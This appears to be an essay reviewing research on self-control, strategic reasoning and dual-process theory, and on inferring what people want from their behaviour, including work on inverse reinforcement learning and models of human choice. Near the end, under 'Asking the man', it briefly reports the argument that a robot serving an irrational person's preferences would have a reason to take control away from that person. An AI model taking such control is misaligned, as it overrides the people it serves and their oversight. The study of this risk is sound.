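Large experiments have given little support to one popular account of why self-control fails. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and others put hungry students in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some could eat the cookies, while others had to eat radishes. The students then worked on a puzzle that they didn't know was unsolvable. Those who had eaten radishes gave up after about 8 minutes, and those who had eaten cookies after about 19. Baumeister and his colleagues argued that self-control uses up a limited resource, and they called the effect ego depletion.

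By 2010 there were nearly 200 experiments on ego depletion, and on average they found a fairly large effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. But journals tend to publish successes, and a set of small experiments can look convincing if the failures go unpublished. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on more than 2,000 people, with a plan fixed in advance, and found an effect of 0.04. Kathleen Vohs, who believed in ego depletion and had done some of the original research, then led another attempt in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 people. It found an effect of 0.06 (Vohs and others, 2021). Effects this small would matter little in practice, and the real effect may be zero.

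Defenders can reply that a few minutes of a dull laboratory task may not be tiring enough. Hofmann's beeper study also seemed to support them, since people who had recently resisted other desires were more likely to give in to the next one. But someone having a hard day will probably both resist more desires and give in to more, even if resisting doesn't cause giving in.

Ego depletion has failed as an explanation of when urges win, but the mixture view doesn't depend on it. Urges can overcome plans even if willpower never runs out.

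### The marshmallow test

Walter Mischel and his colleagues began testing children at a nursery school at Stanford University in the late 1960s. A child could have one treat, such as a marshmallow, at any time, or get two by waiting for the experimenter to come back. When the researchers followed up some of the children years later, those who had waited longer tended to score higher on university entrance tests, with correlations of 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for mathematics. These correlations came from only 35 children, many of whose parents worked or studied at the university.

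Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan (2018) studied more than 900 children from a much wider range of families, concentrating on those whose mothers had not finished college. How long a child waited at age four still predicted achievement at school at fifteen, but the correlation was about half as large as in the original research. It shrank by another two thirds when they accounted for the child's family, home and early abilities. Most of what remained depended on whether a child could wait at least 20 seconds. Waiting time predicted almost nothing about the children's behaviour as teenagers.

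Jessica Sperber and others (2024) followed about 700 people from the same project to age 26. Those who had waited longer on the test had slightly more education and a slightly lower body mass index, with correlations of about 0.17. Nearly all such links disappeared after similar adjustments, and the test did not reliably predict adult health, finances or behaviour.

These adjustments may remove too much. If self-control contributes to a child's early abilities, adjusting for those abilities hides part of its effect. But it now seems very unlikely that a marshmallow test lasting a few minutes reveals a trait that shapes a person's life.

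How long a child waits may not depend on self-control alone. In a study by Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin (2013), an adult promised better art supplies to each of 28 children, then brought them to half of the children and returned to the other half with only an apology. In the marshmallow test that followed, the children who had received the supplies waited about 12 minutes on average, and the others waited about 3. A child who has just seen an adult break a promise has a good reason to eat the marshmallow, so some children who seem impulsive may be planning sensibly.

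Mischel's early experiments on what makes waiting easier are better evidence about urges than his predictions are. In 1970 he and Ebbe Ebbesen varied whether the treats stayed in front of the child. With both treats in view, children waited about one minute on average, and with neither in view, about eleven. The choice and the information were the same in both cases, so a child who only compared one treat now with two later should have waited equally long. Each group had only eight children, so the exact times mean little. Still, the result is what we would expect if seeing food triggers a built-in urge to eat it, and it fits with the behaviour of the smokers who avoided places that made them want a cigarette.

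## How strategically people reason, and whether two systems do it

People can fail to get what they want without giving in to any temptation. A post on the online forum LessWrong describes a man who wants only to become the best comedian ever, and who prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. In reply, Anna Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, tries to explain why so many people pursue their goals in ways that hardly work. She lists eight things that would help and that people do not do automatically:

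- ask what they are trying to achieve
- ask how they would know if they had achieved it, and track their progress
- feel curious about information that would help
- gather that information, for example by asking how others reached the same goal
- test many methods, including unfamiliar ones
- put most of their remaining effort into the methods that work best
- make sure that they really want the goal, and settle their doubts about it in advance
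- use their surroundings and the people around them to stay motivated

Instead, she writes, people act from habit or impulse, or remember a goal and do something that feels connected with it, the way watching cartoons feels connected with learning comedy. Her examples include people who train for years "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type for hours every day with two fingers. Suppose learning to type properly takes 20 hours and saves a tenth of the three hours someone spends typing each day. That person would recover the 20 hours in 67 days, and most typists have years of typing ahead of them.

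Salamon's explanation has two parts. The first is that most ways of pursuing a goal are bad, just as most of what a child could write on a calculus test is wrong. People would find the few good ways automatically only if evolution or culture had pushed them hard to do so, and she thinks neither has. The second is that reasoning doesn't automatically change what people feel like doing. Someone can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still feel afraid to step on it. They could train the fear away by walking across it many times, but people don't automatically do that either.

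Only the second part involves anything like an urge. The first appeals to low ability, as Bostrom's account of the late takeover does.

Salamon offers observations and guesses rather than measurements, such as her suggestion that perhaps 5 per cent of people reason well enough to see why her list would help once someone shows it to them. Other researchers have measured some of the failures she describes. In February 2014 a strike closed parts of the London Underground for two days, forcing many commuters to find another way to work. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems (2017) used travel-card records to show that about one commuter in twenty kept to a new route afterwards. These people had apparently travelled by a worse route for months or years because they had never tested the alternatives. Stigler and Becker's shopper also stops searching, but only when another search isn't worth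 the effort. Larcom and his colleagues argue that trying a different train one morning takes too little effort to explain what the commuters did.

### Being strategic on purpose

Salamon thinks people can train themselves to be much more strategic. One commenter on her essay says study and practice can greatly improve the skill, and a 2023 reply is titled *Humans Can Be Manually Strategic*. If they are right, prompting people to take one of the steps on her list should help them.

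Katherine Milkman and others (2011) tested whether prompting people to make a plan would raise vaccination rates at a large American company that offered its employees free flu shots. All the employees in the experiment were sent a letter with the times and places, and some letters also asked them to write down the date and time they planned to go. Of the employees who were given only the times and places, 33.1 per cent got vaccinated. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among those asked to write down a date and time. The prompt offered no new facts about flu and no reward, so some employees must have been willing to go but had not made even this simple plan. Most people who received the prompt still didn't go, but many of them may not have wanted the vaccine.

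People may also want something different from what they claim to want. In a May 2026 essay, chrislakin extends Salamon's list to people working on their own emotional problems. They do not automatically look for someone similar who has solved the same problem and copy what that person did. Nor do they avoid practitioners who never check whether clients are still better months later, or arrange to pay more for results that last. His best guess is that they want something other than results. For example, a person who says they want to learn Chinese but only plays with a language app may mainly want to enjoy themselves.

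If this guess is right, people are more strategic than Salamon thinks, since someone who wants fun and gets it has chosen well. The guess is also open to Wood and colleagues' complaint that anyone who explains behaviour by goals can always suggest another goal. But the two accounts make different predictions about the language learner. If he wants to speak Chinese and has never thought about how, he should switch when a friend shows him a better method, and be disappointed if he still can't order a meal after two years. If he wants fun, neither the method nor the failure should matter much to him. Salamon notes that people sometimes feel glad or disappointed about their goals, which suggests that these goals are often more than a pretence.

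### Two-thirds of the average

Measuring how strategic someone is gets much easier when the researcher sets the goal. In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and should say 33. Someone who expects the others to reason in this way should say 22. After n steps of this kind, the guess is

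50 × (2/3)ⁿ,

which is about 15 after three steps and less than 1 after ten. If everyone reasons perfectly and knows that everyone else does too, they all say 0.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel ran this game with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round nobody said 0, and the average guess was 36.7. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. One person in ten chose a number above 67, although two-thirds of the average can't be higher than 66.7 even if everyone says 100. But most people were not choosing at random. When Nagel changed the target to half the average, other groups guessed lower, averaging 27.

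People who stopped after two steps may have been good strategists. The average guess was 36.7, and two-thirds of that is about 24.5, so a guess of 22 missed the target by only 2.5. A guess of 33 missed by 8.5, and a guess of 0 by 24.5. If every player guesses either 33 or 0, then 0 is closer to the target only when more than a quarter of them choose it. A player who understood the whole argument but doubted that the others did should have guessed somewhere in the twenties.

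In a version with only two players, low expectations of the other player can't justify choosing a higher number, because the lower number always wins. If one player says 10 and the other says 40, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, which is closer to 10. A player who says 0 therefore can't lose, whatever the other player says. Brit Grosskopf and Nagel (2008) found that a large majority of players still chose another number, including most of a group of professional researchers. In the original game, then, people probably take few steps of reasoning because their own reasoning is limited as well as because they expect little of others.

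Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. The group averages fell from between 33 and 40 in the first round to between 3 and 17 in the last. People apparently got closer to the perfect answer without learning to think further ahead. In each later round, the most common guess was still about two steps down, counting from the previous round's average instead of 50. Nagel found that a simpler rule explained most of the changes: people who had guessed too high for one round aimed relatively lower in the next, and people who had guessed too low aimed relatively higher.

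People may reason more strategically when they have more time and larger prizes. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) reports three contests in British, Spanish and German publications with about 7,900 entrants. Readers had one or two weeks to answer and could win flights to America or several hundred dollars. The average answers were 19, 25 and 22, well below the laboratory average of 37, and the most popular answers were 33, 22 and the perfect answer of 0 or 1. Nobody who explained their choice had stopped after exactly four steps. People seem either to stop early or to realize that the steps can be repeated without end. But the readers had chosen to enter, some of them worked together, and the British newspaper had printed an example in which 20 won, so the lower averages do not prove that time makes people more strategic.

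The number of steps also depends on the game. The psychologist Adam Goodie and his colleagues found that people could quite easily reason through several moves and countermoves in simple, competitive games (Medical Xpress, *New research shows people are better at strategic reasoning than was thought*, 2010). In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on over 90,000 decisions they had collected from more than 2,400 two-player games. The network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did. They concluded that how well people reason about each other varies with the complexity of the game. Calling someone a two-step thinker in general therefore makes little sense.

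### How many moves ahead people plan

The guessing game involves one decision, whereas most plans involve a series of them. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a larger version of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but there are about 12 million billion possible positions.

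The researchers used a computer model to estimate how far ahead each player was thinking, since this can't be observed directly. The model gives each position a rough score by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It then simulates possible moves and replies, extends the most promising line, and drops lines that look bad. It also sometimes leaves a pattern out of its count, just as people sometimes overlook one. The researchers adjusted the model to predict each person's moves as well as possible, then took the length of its best line as that person's planning depth.

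Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. By the last session they were planning about one move deeper and overlooking fewer patterns. Their rating had risen by 90 points on the scale chess players use, so they should score about 63 per cent against their first-session selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. They found a similar increase in depth among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app for fun.

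The model estimates that most people plan four to six moves ahead, but this is probably too high. Players report planning less far ahead, and the model's search often continues after its choice is effectively settled. The estimates fell when the researchers allowed the search to stop earlier, although they still rose with practice. Planning further ahead doesn't guarantee good play. In another experiment, people given 20 seconds per move planned more deeply than people given 5, but they also overlooked more and played no better.

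The reason practice helps is relevant to whether planning is a separate system. Psychologists have long argued about whether chess experts succeed by recognising patterns or by searching further ahead, a debate that *Searching for answers* (2023) discusses. In a memory test, van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players were better at remembering the patterns that matter in the game. If they see these patterns quickly, they can check more positions in the same time and look further ahead, so deliberate planning would depend on an automatic skill.

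People seem to look only one move ahead when they play a game for the first time. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people each play one round of up to six board games, nearly all of them new to the players. In 37 of 41 games, the model that best explained people's moves scored each possible move only by how much it would help the player and hinder the opponent. It did better than a model that looks about five moves ahead, which has to check about 500 times as many positions, and much better than random play.

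Another 238 people read the rules and judged, without playing, how likely each side was to win. A model that simulated about six quick games predicted the average judgements almost as well as possible, given how much people disagreed with each other. These people were thinking fast, but they were also considering the consequences of moves in a game they had never seen, so neither instinct nor old habit can explain their judgements. The games resembled familiar ones, however, and people might do worse in an entirely new situation.

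People can also adjust how far they look ahead. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a phone game in which players collect gems from a grid without visiting any place twice. In some grids, players can always go to the nearest gem, while in others this leads to a dead end and they have to plan as many as eight gems ahead. People tended to begin with the shallowest plan that would work. In *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making*, nearly everyone planned further ahead when more moves were available, though older adults planned about 0.3 fewer steps ahead than younger ones.

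Quentin Huys and others (2012) gave people a maze in which each move won or lost money. People tended to stop considering a route once it involved a large loss, even when bigger gains further on would have made it the best route. Huys and his colleagues describe this as a Pavlovian response, like recoiling from something painful, that affects which plans a person considers. If they are right, an urge can stop a person from forming a plan, and the person may never notice a conflict.

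Wei Ji Ma, who worked with van Opheusden, told Medical Xpress (2023) that researchers still need to connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life. A player knows the goal, the rules and all the possible moves, but the aspiring comedian has to work these out for himself. Most of Salamon's list is about doing that.

### Right answers without deliberation

Many readers know the idea of a mixed mind from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which contrasts a fast, automatic System 1 with a slow, effortful System 2. In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. On the usual account, System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents, and people get the puzzle right only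 if System 2 corrects it.

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) tested this account by asking people to answer each problem twice. People had to give the first answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots or crosses, which left little time or attention for deliberate thought. They could then take as long as they liked to give the second. In one kind of problem, people might learn that a group contains 995 businessmen and 5 firemen, and that one member is brave, then have to decide whether he is more likely to be a businessman or a fireman. The description suggests a fireman, but there are 199 times as many businessmen, so he is probably a businessman unless bravery is at least 199 times as common among firemen.

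Bago and De Neys found that many people who ended with the correct answer had given it at once, and with confidence, so they hadn't needed slow thinking to correct them. The usual account predicts that most of them would have started with the wrong answer. Bago and De Neys later found the same thing with several versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle. Most people still got that puzzle wrong in both their first and final answers, so fast thinking is not generally reliable.

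Some people might deliberate a little even in a few seconds, so we can't be certain that the first answers are purely intuitive. Either way, practice is a likely explanation of them. People have to learn to subtract prices, but someone who has done enough arithmetic may see the answer immediately. Esther Boissin and others (2021) briefly explained the bat-and-ball puzzle to people who had got it wrong, and many of them then solved new versions in their first, hurried answer, so slow reasoning had apparently become fast within one session.

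Slow thinking also corrects intuition less often than one might hope. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with more than 72,000 people, mostly on this puzzle. They tried many ways to make people reflect, but many still kept their first answer even when they saw simple arithmetic that contradicted it. If these people have a second system that checks the first, it was active and still failed to correct the mistake.

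### Whether intuition is generous

Another popular claim links the two systems to morality. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012) put people in groups of four and gave each person 40 cents. Members could put money into a shared pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the four. Each cent given returned only half a cent to the giver, so a selfish player would give nothing. People who had to decide within 10 seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least 10 seconds. Rand and his colleagues concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become greedier when they think.

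Twenty-one laboratories repeated this experiment in 2017. When they included everyone, people in a hurry gave 0.4 percentage points less than people who had to wait, whereas in the original data they gave 8.6 points more. When the laboratories included only people who had kept to the time limits, as Rand and his colleagues had done, people in a hurry gave 10.4 points more.

The second comparison is misleading because about two-thirds of the hurried people had missed the deadline, and those who met it may have been different from the start. Suppose that each condition has 40 keen givers, who always give 80 per cent of their money, and 60 doubtful ones, who always give 40 per cent. The average is 56 per cent in both conditions. If 30 keen givers and 20 doubtful ones meet the deadline, their average is 64 per cent. If the latecomers are ignored, hurrying appears to raise giving by 8 percentage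 points, although it has not changed what anyone gives.

Rand objected that so many people had missed the deadline that the replication was not a good test. But later evidence has given little support to the claim that relying on intuition makes people more cooperative. Amanda Kvarven and others (2020) combined 82 experiments that used time pressure and other methods to make people rely on intuition. They found a small increase in cooperation overall, but no clear effect when they left out six experiments that had encouraged people to follow their emotions. Even if intuition did make people more cooperative, that would not show that generosity is an instinct, since Rand suggests that people learn to cooperate because it usually benefits them in daily life.

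### What would make two systems two

Melnikoff and Bargh criticise the division of mental processes into two types. Psychologists have often described automatic processes as unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient, and deliberate processes as the reverse. But these are four separate properties, which allow 16 combinations, and Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that most mental processes fall into just two of them. Skilled typing, for example, fits neither type. A good typist means to write a word and can stop halfway through, so her typing is intentional and controllable, but she also types without effort and without noticing what each finger does, so it is efficient and largely unconscious.

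Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had answered earlier critics in 2013 by dropping most of the properties on the list. They defined deliberate thinking as requiring working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind and work on them, and as letting people reason about imagined situations. Intuitive thinking, in their account, doesn't require working memory and runs by itself once something triggers it. Speed and the other properties often accompany one type of thinking but don't define it. In 2018 Evans, Stanovich, De Neys and two colleagues replied to Melnikoff and Bargh that the theory depends only on these defining features, so showing that the other properties don't always occur together does not refute it.

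The reply is fair, but it leaves a much weaker theory than most readers of Kahneman have in mind. If we know only that a process runs without working memory, we can't conclude that it is fast, inborn, selfish or wrong. It also isn't obvious that working memory divides thinking into two kinds, because tasks need different amounts of it. An adult needs almost none to multiply 6 by 7, some for 6 by 17, and a lot for 16 by 17.

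De Neys has since argued that it doesn't matter whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. Existing evidence can't settle the question, he wrote in 2021, and researchers can study how people switch between the two without settling it. In 2023 he proposed that a problem brings several intuitions to mind at once, and that people start to deliberate when two of these are about equally strong. In a simple version of his idea,

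uncertainty = 1 − the difference in strength between the two intuitions,

and a person stops to think when uncertainty is above 0.5. Suppose that "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.2. Uncertainty is then 0.3, and the person gives the wrong answer without thinking further. If a teacher explains the puzzle and "5 cents" rises to 0.8, uncertainty is 0.9 and the person stops to think. With more practice, "5 cents" might reach 0.95 while "10 cents" falls to 0.3. Uncertainty is then 0.35, and the person gives the right answer at once.

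This model is more useful than the older picture because it explains why people sometimes fail to think when they should, and how one person can go from answering quickly but wrongly, to answering correctly but slowly, to answering both quickly and correctly. However, it is a model of how people solve puzzles, and it doesn't deal with someone who has thought carefully, knows that eating the cheese is a bad idea, and eats it anyway.

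Experiments with games have measured the limits of people's strategic reasoning well, but tests have not supported a clean division between a fast system and a slow one. This is less of a problem for the mixture view than it may seem, because urges can be slow and plans can be quick. A man may spend a year planning to humiliate a rival out of anger, and someone playing her first game may need only a second to block her opponent's line when that best serves her goal. We therefore can't tell from how long a decision took whether an urge caused it.

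## Inferring what people want when their behaviour is mixed

On Sunday, a man on a diet orders fruit for Wednesday's office party. At the party, someone puts a cake in front of him, and he eats a slice. A friend who wants to help him at the next party has to decide whether he wants to eat cake or stick to his diet.

Suppose a man plans to diet but then eats cake, and his friend wonders whether to keep cake away from him. On the mixture view, the diet may have been his plan and the cake an urge, so the friend should keep it away. On the single-planner view, he may have weighed up the cake and decided it was worth it. The economics paper *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that the answer depends on why his preference changed. If he gave in to temptation, the friend should probably go by his earlier preference, but if his circumstances changed, the later one seems the right guide.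 For example, if his doctor had since told him he was underweight, eating the cake would not be a lapse. The friend can't tell why his preference changed just from seeing that he ate the cake.

Computer scientists have the same problem when they write programs that learn what people want. In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way, from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. This requires an assumption about how well people pursue their rewards. The usual one is that people are nearly rational, so that the better an action is, the more likely they are to choose it. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If the man eats cake at seven parties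 out of ten, then

value of eating − value of refusing = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

The program therefore infers that he prefers the cake and treats his three refusals as slips.

Inferring what people want from what they do works if their mistakes are random. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. This person makes the same mistake every day, so a program could predict their smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

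### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how deep the problem goes. They divide a person into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. If π is everything the person would do in every possible situation, then

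p(R) = π.

An observer has to infer both p and R from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, even for an observer who knows π perfectly. Any reward is compatible with π, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π anyway. For example, we could claim that the man at the party wants only to keep a lighthouse and is very bad at pursuing that goal, and the claim would fit his behaviour.

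If a planner p and a reward R fit someone's behaviour, their opposites fit it equally well. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. Behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish someone who always gets what he wants from someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

Here are three pairs that fit the man who orders fruit on Sunday and eats cake on Wednesday:

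| Planner | Reward | How to help him |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: always chooses what he wants most | He wants to order fruit on Sunday and to eat cake on Wednesday | Take his order, then serve the cake |
| Perverse: always chooses what he wants least | He wants not to order fruit on Sunday and not to eat cake on Wednesday | Cancel his order, then take the cake away |
| Biased: gives extra weight to the present | He wants both cake and health, and health slightly more | Take his order, then keep the cake out of sight |

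As an example of the third pair, suppose the cake gives him 5 units of pleasure and later reduces his health by 6 units, and present bias makes him multiply anything in the future by 0.7. On Sunday he values the cake at 0.7 × (5 − 6) = −0.7, so he orders fruit. On Wednesday he values it at 5 − 0.7 × 6 = 0.8, so he eats it.

Watching him at more parties may not help, because we can extend the first two pairs to fit whatever he does there. This is a precise version of Wood and colleagues' complaint that someone who explains behaviour by goals can always suggest another goal. The same complaint applies to anyone who blames every lapse on an urge.

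### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether preferring simple explanations would rule out the perverse planner, which seems absurd. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding one short step, which runs the planner on the reward, turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the man's behaviour. So no pair that fits can have a program much shorter than the shortest one for his behaviour.

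The perfect and perverse pairs come very close to this limit. We build the perfect pair by taking the description of his behaviour and adding a line that rewards him for whatever he does. We build the perverse pair by penalising him for whatever he does and having him choose the worst option. The biased pair also has a mirror image, in which he wants bad health and unpleasant food, and producing it takes only two minus signs.

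The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to specify how biased the man is in each situation, though Armstrong and Mindermann say this part of their case is a conjecture. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of someone's planner would have to include such details. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. The sensible pair could be a single symbol in a specially designed language, but the designer would already have to know which pair was the sensible one.

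We may still be able to know what other people want. People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone.

It may also help to know how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. She makes the same move in both cases, though her aims are opposite. If we could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's confidence, we could tell which aim she had. With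 a real person, we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards.

### Building in known biases

Evans and colleagues add present bias to the program's model of the person. The person divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. In one example, Alice is looking for lunch in a small simulated town. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch, so a program that assumes near-rationality has to treat her route as a mistake. The new program can instead infer that she values the cafe more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them when they are close. The same reasoning applies to the man at the party. Suppose the cake's pleasure is 5 and he multiplies future values by 0.7. The harm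 to his health must then matter to him by more than 5 units, or he would not have ordered fruit, and by less than about 7.1, or he would not have eaten the cake.

In another example, someone eats doughnuts at two lunches and goes to the cafe once, by a long route that avoids the doughnut shop. A program that doesn't allow for present bias infers that this person prefers doughnuts. A program that does gives a 59 per cent probability that they prefer the cafe. Of the 50 people Evans and colleagues asked, 54 per cent chose the cafe. This is too close to half to be strong support, but it suggests that people don't just count visits. When people knew nothing about someone's past lunches or knowledge of the town, they explained the route by ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing about a nearer doughnut shop, more often than by temptation.

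Knowing someone's bias can even make their wishes easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever rewards lie near it, so we don't learn which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows us their preference.

This approach assumes that the program's list of biases includes the right one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks. She misses the deadline despite losing sleep to work on it, because she underestimated how long it would take. A program whose list contained only present bias might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

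Evans and colleagues also assume that a person wants whatever they would choose without present bias. They may well be right, but they have decided in advance whether the person wants the cake or the diet.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming it. They used simulated walkers on a grid so that they knew what each walker wanted. Some walkers were perfectly rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted. The program was built on the assumption that a walker plans the same way on similar grids. That is not enough because of mirror images, so they also tried either giving the program what the walker wants on some of the grids or assuming that the walker is close to rational.

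Each method's score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the reward the method had inferred. Methods that learned how the walker plans averaged about 90 per cent when they were given the rewards on some grids, and about 86 per cent when they instead assumed that the walker was close to rational. Methods that did not learn this scored 80 per cent if they assumed a noisily rational walker and 67 per cent if they assumed a perfectly rational one. But learning how the walker plans also introduced errors. When the walker was perfectly rational, the method that was given some rewards scored 87 per cent, whereas a method with an exact model of the walker's planning scored 98 per cent.

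In the most telling result, a version that made neither of the extra assumptions predicted a rational walker's moves on new grids better than any other version, at 72 per cent against 64 per cent for the next best. Yet acting on the reward it inferred earned only about 3 per cent of what was available.

Shah and colleagues did not test real people, who may plan differently in different parts of their lives. The experiments on tedious work and money suggest that present bias depends on what people are choosing. We can learn how a chess player plans from his mistakes because we know he wants to win, but we may not learn much from them about what he does when offered cake.

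### Asking the man

On Thursday the man says he wishes he had refused the cake. This is very useful evidence in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because speaking is also behaviour. A perverse planner would also say the opposite of what he wanted. So we have to assume that people usually know what they want and mean what they say.

Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to be cautious about inferring what people want. People's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one experiment, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. In another, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

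The man's answers may also change. On Sunday he says he wants to lose weight, on Wednesday that life is short, and on Thursday that he is sorry. We can't settle what he wants by counting his answers, because he spends far more of his week away from cakes than in front of them. If we go by his calmer moments, we assume that his plans reflect what he wants and his urges do not. That is often reasonable, but some plans are bad. A student may resolve to revise for three nights without sleep and doze off on the second, when sleep is probably what she needs. If Hume was right that the passions set our ends, the pleasure of the cake should count for something even if the diet matters more.

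Commitments that cost money are stronger evidence than words. If the man pays a colleague to keep cake away from him, we can infer that he wants to avoid it by assuming only that he would not give up money for nothing. Together with his order on Sunday and his regret on Thursday, the payment would be a good reason to believe that he wants the diet. We could still explain all of this by supposing that he is a perverse planner, but we would have to drop the assumption about money, which we make about everyone else.

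Even a correct inference can be dangerous if the observer has power over the person. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would have a reason to take control away from that person. A friend who hides the cake is being kind, but most people would not want a friend to make all their decisions.

### Predicting without separating urges from plans

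Another approach is to predict what people do without inferring what they want. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each experiment as text and used it to further train a language model, which they called Centaur. The model has no separate parts for habits, drives and planning.

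Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the two were compared. The probability it gave to the choice a person made had a geometric mean of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on the two-step task. Its training data included a version with a story about spaceships, but not Feher da Silva and Hare's version with magic carpets. On the carpet version, Centaur gave people's choices an average probability of about 60 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent for a model that explicitly combined model-based and model-free learning. When Centaur played the two-step task itself, some of its games looked purely model-based, some purely model-free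 and some mixed, much like those of human players. So a system with no built-in division between habit and planning can behave like a mixture of the two, and can predict people's choices better than a model that has that division.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. No established theory of the mind allows, for example, memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes, but Orr and colleagues think Centaur could reproduce such a pattern as easily as a real one. They also note that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model shares their mental processes.

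Binz and colleagues have a partial answer. In one test, Centaur predicted 64 per cent of people's responses but only 35 per cent of an artificial agent's. This shows that training made Centaur specific to humans, whereas the critics' point is that the same method could have fitted a very different creature. The critics are right that Centaur does not explain why people choose as they do, but it can help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler rule did not, and used them to improve the rule until it predicted as well as Centaur.

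Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur reads a description of each experiment, while many of the human participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly. Nobody has given people the written versions to check whether they behave the same way. This matters especially for urges, since reading the word "cake" is not much like seeing or smelling one.

### Simulated people with habits

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, take the opposite approach and build the division in. Their simulated people go about daily tasks such as making dinner. One part of the program finds habits that fit the surroundings, from a collection of 571 that the researchers supplied. Another proposes actions that serve the current goal and imagines their results. An arbiter then chooses the action with the highest

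w × value for the goal + (1 − w) × strength of habit,

where w falls when the simulated person is stressed, tired or mentally overloaded.

Suppose someone wants to keep to a diet. Eating cake has a value of 0.3 and a habit strength of 0.8, while eating fruit has a value of 0.8 and a habit strength of 0. If w is 0.7, fruit scores higher, at 0.56 to 0.45. If stress lowers w to 0.56, cake scores higher, at 0.52 to 0.45.

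Bao and colleagues asked 94 people which of two sequences of behaviour seemed more human. The judges preferred the full system to a version with only the goal-directed part. They chose the full system over real human behaviour in 43 per cent of comparisons using written descriptions and 46 per cent of those using animations. In a separate evaluation by a language model, the full system averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 72 for the best earlier system.

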